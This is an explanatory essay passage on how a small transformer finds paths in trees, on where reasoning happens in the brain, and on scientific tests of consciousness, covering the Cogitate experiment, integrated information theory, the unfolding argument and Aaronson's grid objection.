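Researchers have recovered a step-by-step procedure from at least one small network. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees of 16 points. A tree is a branching diagram in which each point has one parent and up to two children. The network received a shuffled list of parent–child pairs, a starting point at the top and a goal at the bottom, and had to name each point on the way down. It gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees it hadn't seen in training.

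In a small tree with the pairs 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 5→7 and 5→8, the network has to find the path from 1 to 7. If it worked down from 1, it would have to choose between 2 and 3, and neither pair that begins with 1 shows which leads to 7. Working up is easier because 7 has only one parent. The network therefore starts at 7 and climbs one level of the tree per layer.

| Layer | What it does | Point found |
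|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores each point's parent alongside it, and copies the goal to the place where the answer will appear | 7 |
| 2 | Looks up the parent of 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Looks up the parent of 5 | 2 |
| 4 | Looks up the parent of 2 | 1 |

It has now reached the starting point by way of 2, so its first move is to 2. It then repeats the calculation to choose the move from 2, and so on. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that a solver has to find the upward path first and then reverse it to get the downward path.

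Brinkmann and colleagues tested the account by swapping activations between trees. If layer 3 only finds the point two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same point there, even if the trees otherwise differ. The team made such swaps in every layer, and the network performed nearly as well as before on paths of up to five steps.

The network can climb only five levels in this way, because the first layer does the preparation and each of the other five can climb one level. For longer paths, it also climbs from other points in the tree at the same time, stores these partial paths at spare positions in its input, such as commas, and joins those that overlap. When the team replaced the contents of these positions with material from other trees, the network did just as well on paths of up to four steps and almost as well on paths of five,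 but much worse on longer ones. The account predicted that the damage would begin beyond five steps, so this result strongly supports it.

When climbing isn't enough, the network also uses a rule of thumb. It favours children of the current point that have children of their own, since a dead end can't lead to a distant goal.

By the definition used here, this network reasons about short paths. It reaches each answer, even on new trees, through intermediate results that depend on earlier ones, and swapping those results has the expected effects. But it can't climb a sixth level because it has no layers left. HRM and TRM don't have this restriction because they can reuse their weights, but nobody has found comparable steps in them. The task also made the analysis easier because each intermediate result is a numbered point that researchers knew to look for.

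Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled lists of pairs but analysed only trees whose pairs were listed from the bottom up. They gave each point one symbol as a parent and another as a child, which ordinary language doesn't do. They say their findings don't show that transformers can reason in general.

### Where people reason

Wang and colleagues defended a network that reasons without words partly by arguing that people use language as a tool for communication and don't depend on it to think. Brain research supports much of this, though it has revealed far more about where in the brain reasoning happens than about how it works.

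When people in an fMRI scanner do a harder version of almost any task, such as arithmetic, remembering locations or ignoring a misleading word, the same regions of the frontal and parietal lobes become more active. The British neuroscientist John Duncan named these the *multiple-demand* regions. In 2013, he, Evelina Fedorenko and Nancy Kanwisher found that these regions responded to difficulty across seven quite different tasks. In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues found that, among 80 patients with brain injuries, damage to these regions predicted lower scores on tests of solving unfamiliar problems, while damage elsewhere did not.

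Language depends mostly on other regions, in the frontal and temporal lobes and usually on the left. These regions respond strongly when people read or hear sentences, but hardly at all when people do arithmetic. In one part of the frontal lobe, the two kinds of region lie side by side. Their positions differ from person to person, so averaging many people's scans can make them look like one region.

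In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain and a severe loss of grammar. The men could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets, where the order of the steps matters. An adult can therefore do at least some kinds of multi-step calculation after losing most of the ability to build or understand sentences.

These men had learned language and arithmetic long before their injuries, so they don't show that anyone could learn to reason without language. Juliana Baldo and colleagues reported in 2005 that stroke patients with worse language tended to do worse at discovering a hidden rule for sorting cards. This could be because strokes often damage an area large enough to affect the regions for both language and reasoning, or because silent speech helps with some problems. The men who kept their arithmetic are stronger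 evidence for the narrower point that an ability can survive without grammar, since one clear case is enough to show it.

None of this reveals the procedure a person uses. Someone solving the tree puzzle above in a scanner could climb from the goal, as the transformer does, or start at the top, try a branch and go back when it fails. Both methods are harder on longer paths, so the multiple-demand regions would probably become more active either way. The extra activity might come from storing partial results, choosing the next step or just paying closer attention. Damaging a region doesn't reveal its job either, just as breaking a transistor in the microprocessor didn't reveal what that transistor did.

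Recordings from single neurons give more direct evidence of the steps in reasoning. In 2006, Hajime Mushiake and colleagues trained monkeys to move a cursor through a maze to a goal several moves away. Before the first move, the firing of some neurons in the frontal lobe already depended on the direction of later moves. In 2022, a German team led by Esther Kutter reported that some neurons in patients with epilepsy fired more during addition and others fired more during subtraction, whether the instruction was a word or a symbol.

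In 2024, Hristos Courellis and colleagues recorded neurons while patients learned which button to press for each of several pictures. The correct buttons occasionally switched without warning. A patient who had worked out the hidden rule could see one picture's button change and immediately change their answers for the others. Neurons in the hippocampus represented the hidden state of the task in much the same way for different pictures, but only when patients could make this inference. Telling patients the rule produced a similar representation.

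This is better evidence than a successful probe alone, because the pattern came and went with the ability. It still doesn't show how one surprising result led a patient to revise the other answers. The team didn't replace one pattern with another to see whether the patient would press a different button. Brinkmann and colleagues could run that kind of test on every layer of their transformer. The hippocampus also isn't one of the multiple-demand regions, and the part of the frontal lobe that the team recorded from didn't show the pattern. The most detailed recordings of human inference therefore come from outside the regions most closely linked to solving new problems in studies of brain scans and injuries.

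## Testing for experience in human brains and in small circuits

A system could lack experience without ever showing it in its behavior, whereas one that doesn't know the streets of Manhattan or can't solve a Sudoku will eventually give a wrong answer. Researchers generally believe people who describe their experiences. But babies, mice and unresponsive patients can't describe theirs, and a chatbot trained on human writing can produce sentences about feelings whether or not it has any. Researchers have no agreed way to measure experience in these cases.

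The closest thing to a test for experience is the *perturbational complexity index*, or PCI. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the brain's electrical response at the scalp. When people are awake, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthetic, it stays close to the site of the pulse and looks much the same at every electrode. PCI expresses this difference as a number. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries.

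But researchers could only learn what a high PCI means from people who were able to report their experiences. Applying it to an injured patient assumes that PCI and experience are linked in the same way in a damaged brain, which seems reasonable, but applying it to a computer chip would assume far more. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the general point in a 2019 talk, *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, that nobody has an independent "consciousness-meter" for checking a theory's predictions.

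Even healthy adults' reports don't remove every difficulty. Many experiments compare trials in which a person sees a picture with trials in which the same picture goes unseen, for example because another follows it too quickly. Hakwan Lau and colleagues argue in *Neuron* that the methods used to hide the picture also weaken the brain's processing of it, according to The Brighter Side of News' *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* A brain signal that appears only when people see the picture may therefore reflect better processing rather than experience.

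### The hard problem

The philosopher David Chalmers gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1995. Chalmers thinks that even if neuroscientists could explain everything the brain does, including how it tells red from green and how it produces the words "I'm in pain", they would still not have explained why any of this comes with experience. He calls this the *hard problem*. In Aaronson's version, we can take any description of the world and imagine the same world without experience, and nothing observable would be different.

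Daniel Dennett, Keith Frankish and other philosophers reply that the problem rests on a mistaken picture of experience. They accept that people feel pain in the everyday sense, but deny that pain has a further, private quality that would remain unexplained once all of its effects on thought and behaviour were explained. They think science has to explain why people are so convinced that this quality exists. They argue that Chalmers's imagined people without experience would be just as convinced as we are, for the same physical reasons, so our conviction is poor evidence that the quality exists. Critics answer that a pain that seems to hurt does hurt, so people cannot be mistaken about it.

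If Dennett and Frankish are right, brain research could in principle explain everything about experience that needs explaining. But they would still have to say which processes amount to pain, or accept that for some animals and machines the question has no sharp answer. So both sides face what Aaronson calls the "pretty-hard problem" of finding a criterion for deciding which physical systems have experience.

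### Two theories

*Global neuronal workspace theory*, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, explains consciousness by what the brain does with information. Many specialised processes run at once without our noticing them. According to the theory, a piece of information becomes conscious when a network of distant regions suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain, so that the person can talk about it, remember it or act on it. The theory's defenders call this amplification "ignition" and give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

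*Integrated information theory* (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, starts from experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) lists five properties that every experience is supposed to have: it exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unitary, definite and structured. The theory then identifies what a physical system would need in order to match them. Roughly, its parts must affect one another in ways that they could not if separated, and a number called Φ (phi) measures how much they do. IIT's defenders expect that, within the human brain, Φ is highest towards the back of the cortex, in a region they call the posterior "hot zone".

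The two theories therefore disagree about anatomy, which researchers can study, and about what experience is for. Information in the workspace is available for use, whereas under IIT a system could have experience without using it for anything.

### What the Cogitate experiment found

Supporters of both theories joined neutral researchers in a project called Cogitate. They agreed in advance on an experiment, what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nature*, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

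The 256 participants watched pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each picture faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials, participants looked out for two targets, such as one face and one object, so half of the pictures belonged to categories that didn't matter for the task. This helped the team separate seeing a picture from responding to it. The team scanned 120 people with fMRI and used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record the magnetic fields of brain activity in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

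| Question | Workspace theory | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | Predicted in the front. Found for category, but not for identity and hardly at all for orientation | Predicted mostly at the back. Found |
| How does it change over time? | Predicted bursts in the front when the picture appears and when it vanishes. Only the first occurred | Predicted activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts. Found for category, but not for orientation |
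| Which regions act together? | Predicted a brief link between the front and areas that recognise faces or objects. Absent on the planned measure, present on a later one | Predicted a lasting link among areas at the back. Only a brief one occurred |

To look for information about a picture in the recordings, the team trained a program to identify what the person was seeing. With electrodes at the back of the brain, the program distinguished faces from objects more than 95% of the time. With electrodes in the front, it was right about 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It could also identify a face's orientation from the back of the brain. In the front, only MEG showed any sign of orientation, with 35% accuracy against 33% for guessing, and that signal may have leaked in from the back.

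The timing results were worse for the workspace theory. Of 655 electrodes in the front of the brain, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none responded both when it appeared and when it vanished. The analysis could detect this double response, since it found ten electrodes in visual areas that showed it. Ferrante and colleagues consider its absence in the front especially surprising because participants plainly saw the picture give way to a blank screen, which the workspace should have registered.

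The results narrowly supported IIT's prediction about timing. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity for as long as the picture lasted, and MEG didn't confirm the pattern. According to IIT, the state of the whole network, both its activity and its connections, determines what a person experiences. Its defenders had therefore predicted that a lasting experience would come with a lasting link between early visual areas and the areas that recognise faces and objects. The lack of such a link was IIT's most direct failure.

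### The defenders' answers

Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch replied that the results support IIT's claim that the back of the cortex is enough for experience. They blamed the lack of a lasting link on a shortage of electrodes, and the patients did have only 12 in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the front. This is a reasonable explanation for the electrode results but a less convincing one for the MEG results. MEG covered those areas in every participant and also found only brief links, although it measures such links less precisely. The results can't show that the back of the cortex is enough, because every participant's frontal lobes were working too.

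*GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* defends the workspace theory. It notes that the front of the brain ignited when pictures appeared, at the predicted time and even when the picture didn't matter for the task. It also objects that participants could see every picture clearly, so the experiment never compared conscious with unconscious processing, which is what the theory is mainly about. But without that comparison, the ignition can't count as a sign of experience, since unseen pictures might have produced it too. The reply also doesn't explain the missing response at the end of each picture.

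Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They also acknowledge that they tested the theories' claims about the human brain rather than their mathematical or computational cores, and that a theorist could change the anatomical claims and keep the core. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), the theories could not have been compared without this compromise. The limitation matters a great deal for small circuits, because they have no prefrontal cortex or hot zone and we would need the cores, which Cogitate didn't test, to judge them.

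In 1998, Koch bet Chalmers that researchers would locate the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. He conceded in 2023, when the team announced its first results, and gave Chalmers a bottle of Madeira.

### Later tests

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride et al., 2026) describes further planned experiments, on monkeys and mice. Its authors include supporters of both theories. Animal experiments can record from single neurons, which Cogitate did not do. But a mouse can't say what it saw, so researchers have to infer its experience from its behaviour.

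A project called Intrepid compares IIT with two other theories. One of its experiments concerns the blind spot, the patch of each eye where the optic nerve leaves and nothing detects light. IIT's defenders predict that differences in the brain's wiring will distort a person's sense of space there, even where the neurons involved are inactive. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes the plan but reports no results. The experiment seems a better test than most because few other theories imply that wiring alone would have this effect.

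More experiments of this kind may not be enough. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that Cogitate revealed more about the limits of current measurements than about the theories. Several other theories share the failed predictions, so the failures don't single out one theory as wrong. In 2026 Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, two senior researchers in the field, argued in *Neuron* that grand theories of consciousness had not proved their worth.

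### How to calculate integrated information

In a small circuit, researchers can know every part and connection, and IIT provides a calculation to apply to them. In outline, it goes like this:

1. List the circuit's possible states and the probability that each state leads to each of the others.
2. Treat all the possible previous and next states as equally likely, and work out how far the current state narrows them down.
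3. Cut the circuit into parts by replacing the signals that cross the cut with noise, and work out how much of that information disappears. Do this for every possible cut.
4. Take the cut that does the least damage. The information that disappears there is the circuit's *system integrated information*, φₛ.
5. Compare φₛ with the value for every overlapping system. Only the system with the highest value has experience.
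6. Repeat a similar calculation for all the groups of parts within that system, and add up the results to get Φ.

Suppose two units can be on or off, and each copies the other's last state. If the current state is (on, off), the next must be (off, on). This narrows four possible states to one, which is 2 bits of information. If we cut the wire from one unit to the other and replace its signal with random input, we can no longer predict the unit that receives it, so we lose 1 bit. Any other cut loses at least as much, so the pair is integrated. IIT's actual formulas are more complicated, but they use the same idea.

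If we remove the wire from the second unit back to the first, only the first can affect the other. Cuts in IIT have a direction, and a cut that blocks signals from the second unit to the first now blocks nothing, so no information disappears and φₛ is zero. Every feed-forward network has a cut like this because its signals never return, so the network as a whole scores zero however large it is. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives two examples from the IIT literature. A network with very little feedback has a Φ of 0.48, while a lattice with a great deal of feedback has a Φ of 11,452.

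Under the comparison with overlapping systems, our pair of units would stop having an experience of its own if someone wired it into a larger circuit with a higher φₛ, even if the two units went on working exactly as before.

The work also grows quickly with the number of units. There is only one way to divide two units into two groups, but there are 32,767 ways to divide the 16 units of ARC's 432-parameter network. For the roundworm's 302 neurons, the number of ways has 91 digits. These counts cover only divisions into two groups, and IIT also requires divisions into three or more.

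### Same answers, different scores

IIT applies to physical objects rather than to programs. If a recurrent network runs on an ordinary computer, whether there is any experience, according to the theory, depends on how the computer's chips are wired and not on the network's design. We therefore have to imagine networks built as physical circuits to see what the theory implies about recurrence.

ARC's ten-parameter network has two units, takes two numbers, and outputs the position of the smaller one. In a physical version, two electronic units would send signals to each other and process both numbers in turn. We could also build an unrolled copy with four units. One pair would process the first number and pass its activations through copies of the original connections to a second pair, which would process the second number. The unrolled copy would do the same calculations in the same order,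 so it would always give the same answer.

| | Recurrent circuit | Unrolled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 | 4 |
| Answer for any two numbers | The position of the smaller | The same |
| Signals return to earlier units | Yes | No |
| φₛ of the whole | Can be above zero | Zero |

(To calculate φₛ, we would have to round the activations to a limited number of levels, because the method needs a finite list of states.)

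Under IIT, therefore, the recurrent circuit could have a very slight experience, but the copy as a whole could not have any. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020) contrasts this with functionalism, the view that experience depends on the function a system carries out. A functionalist who looks only at that function would judge the two circuits alike. The example doesn't refute either view, because nobody has an independent way to find out whether a two-unit circuit feels anything.

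In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this kind of case into the *unfolding argument* against IIT and similar theories. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report and do.
2. For any recurrent system, there could be a feed-forward system that responds to every input in the same way.
3. No test based on reports and behaviour could distinguish these two systems.
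4. Scientists can't use a system's internal structure as evidence of its experience instead, because they are trying to find out which structures matter.
5. IIT implies that the recurrent system can have experience and that the feed-forward one can't.

Suppose the recurrent system is a person and the feed-forward one gives all the same reports. If we trust the feed-forward system's reports, IIT is false, and if we don't, no experiment could check IIT's claim. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or unscientific.

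Unrolling is always possible in principle for a limited time. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) restates the result as showing that a feed-forward system with a Φ of zero can perfectly imitate any conscious system with feedback. But the copy needs a new set of units for every step. Unrolling a human brain for one hour at a thousand steps per second would take 3.6 million copies of its 86 billion neurons. So we can unroll small circuits, which can't report anything, but not the brains whose reports we trust. Doerig and colleagues' argument still applies, because it concerns what we could learn from such a copy if someone built one.

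### Replies to the unfolding argument

Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied in 2019 that the argument assumes behaviourism or functionalism. IIT's defenders start from their own experience, which they know about without observing anyone's behaviour. They can study how their own brains change as their experience changes, find the theory that fits best and apply it to other systems. Doerig and two colleagues later answered that first-person experience can't save the theory. A person with an unrolled brain would claim to know about experience in the same way, and would write the same papers about it.

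An experimenter can tell the two circuits apart without looking inside, by breaking a wire that carries numbers into one unit. The recurrent circuit then mishandles both numbers, whereas the unrolled copy mishandles only one. Someone could also use this test to deny that the systems are indistinguishable, but it reveals only their wiring, which nobody disputes. According to the argument's fourth premise, wiring isn't evidence of experience until a theory connects the two.

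I think a better reply on IIT's behalf is that scientists often accept claims they can't check directly. Physicists believe what general relativity implies about the inside of a black hole because the theory has succeeded elsewhere. If IIT did much better than its rivals in tests on people, we would have some reason to trust what it implies about an unrolled copy. So far it hasn't. Barrett and colleagues point out that the PCI results, among the best evidence for IIT, fit weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably the workspace theory too.

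The unfolding argument threatens other theories besides IIT. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) describes a general dilemma. If a theory's predictions can vary while reports stay the same, someone can construct a case in which the two conflict. If the predictions always follow the reports, no experiment can contradict the theory. This suggests that the problem comes mainly from having only reports to test against, rather than from a defect specific to IIT.

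### The conscious grid

Aaronson criticized IIT on different grounds in his 2014 blog post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He argued that very simple networks of logic gates would have an enormous Φ, although hardly anyone would think they had rich experiences. His example uses expander graphs, which stay well connected however you divide them.

A large enough flat square grid of gates, each connected to its neighbours, would have a higher Φ than a human brain, whatever the brain's Φ turned out to be. A grid of *n* gates has √*n* on each side, so a cut through the middle severs about √*n* connections. (The calculation adjusts for the size of the parts, so cutting off one corner doesn't count as the weakest cut.) Φ therefore grows roughly as √*n*. If the brain's Φ were a million, a grid with a million gates on each side would match it without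 computing anything of interest.

Tononi accepted the consequence and, according to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, went further than he had to by agreeing that even a flat grid of XOR gates would be conscious. He invited Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. Someone who does this experiences empty space, with countless places next to and inside one another, and IIT's defenders think that a grid of neurons in the visual cortex provides this experience. According to Barrett and colleagues, the connected patches of a grid overlap in the same pattern as the regions we can pick out in our field of view. They count this as an achievement because no other leading theory explains why space feels the way it does. But this match doesn't show that anything with the pattern has the experience.

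In *Integrated Information Theory*, a later post on his blog, Aaronson accused Tononi of using intuition only when it helped. Tononi had argued that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain below the cortex, should have a low Φ, and that this supported IIT because most people assume the cerebellum isn't conscious. Yet he dismissed the equally common belief that a grid isn't conscious. IIT's defenders could answer that the view of the cerebellum rests on evidence, because people with severe damage to it still report rich experiences. But those reports come from the rest of the brain, so they show that a person can do without the cerebellum but don't rule out that it has experience of its own.

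To make the grid less of a problem for the theory, Barrett and colleagues recommend describing experience with several quantities instead of Φ alone, such as how much it changes and how complex it is. An idle grid would have a high Φ, but its experience would be an empty space in which nothing happened, not even the passing of time. This helps more with idle grids than with active ones, because a grid of XOR gates with a few switched on can pass through many different patterns.

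They also accept that under IIT all matter belongs to some conscious system, though nearly all of these systems would have almost no content. They don't regard this as a serious objection, since every known position on the hard problem has some implausible consequence.

### Can anyone test the theory?

After Cogitate's first results in 2023, researchers argued publicly about whether IIT was a scientific theory. Nautilus calls the charge of pseudoscience unwarranted but also criticises the defence of IIT.

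The dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system, as Barrett and colleagues emphasise. Researchers have calculated it only for idealised networks of on/off units that change in steps. One obstacle is that the calculation requires the present state alone to determine the probabilities of the next one. Suppose a light flashes every third second. If we know only that it's off now, we can't tell whether it will flash next, because that depends on how long it has been off. Most practical descriptions of a brain also depend on earlier states, so the theory gives no unique answer for them.

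It is also unclear which description of a chip to use. A chip can be described as logic gates, transistors or atoms, and its voltages vary continuously. IIT's rule is to use the description with the highest integrated information, but nobody has worked out how to search for it. The calculation doesn't work for continuous quantities without fixed limits, because it has to treat every state as equally likely.

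When researchers say they have approximated Φ in a person, they have measured something else that they hope is related to it. Barrett and colleagues want them to call such measures proxies. An approximation has a limit on its error, and PCI and the other proxies have no such limit. In simple models, different proxies for Φ often moved in opposite directions after the same change. A successful prediction about PCI therefore supports IIT only indirectly.

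IIT's defenders point to predictions that would distinguish it from other theories. Tononi holds that inactive neurons contribute to experience, so disabling neurons that were already silent could change what a person experiences. But if those neurons would have stayed silent anyway, disabling them changes nothing else in the brain, including the activity that makes the person speak. The person would give the same report either way, so a report could not confirm the change. The blind-spot experiment avoids this problem because it tests for effects that people can report, but for the same reason its results will be open to other explanations.

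The disagreement extends to machines whose wiring engineers know completely. In 2026 Anil Seth, Ned Block and Tononi argued in *Nature* that AI running on silicon is unlikely to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, objects that they define intelligence so broadly that any ability a psychologist could measure counts as intelligence and not as evidence of consciousness. More data about the chips would not settle this. With a version of IIT that worked for real objects, a researcher could infer from a complete description of a chip whether it has experiences, but a functionalist could infer the opposite from the same description. No experiment so far gives us a good enough reason to choose between the two views.
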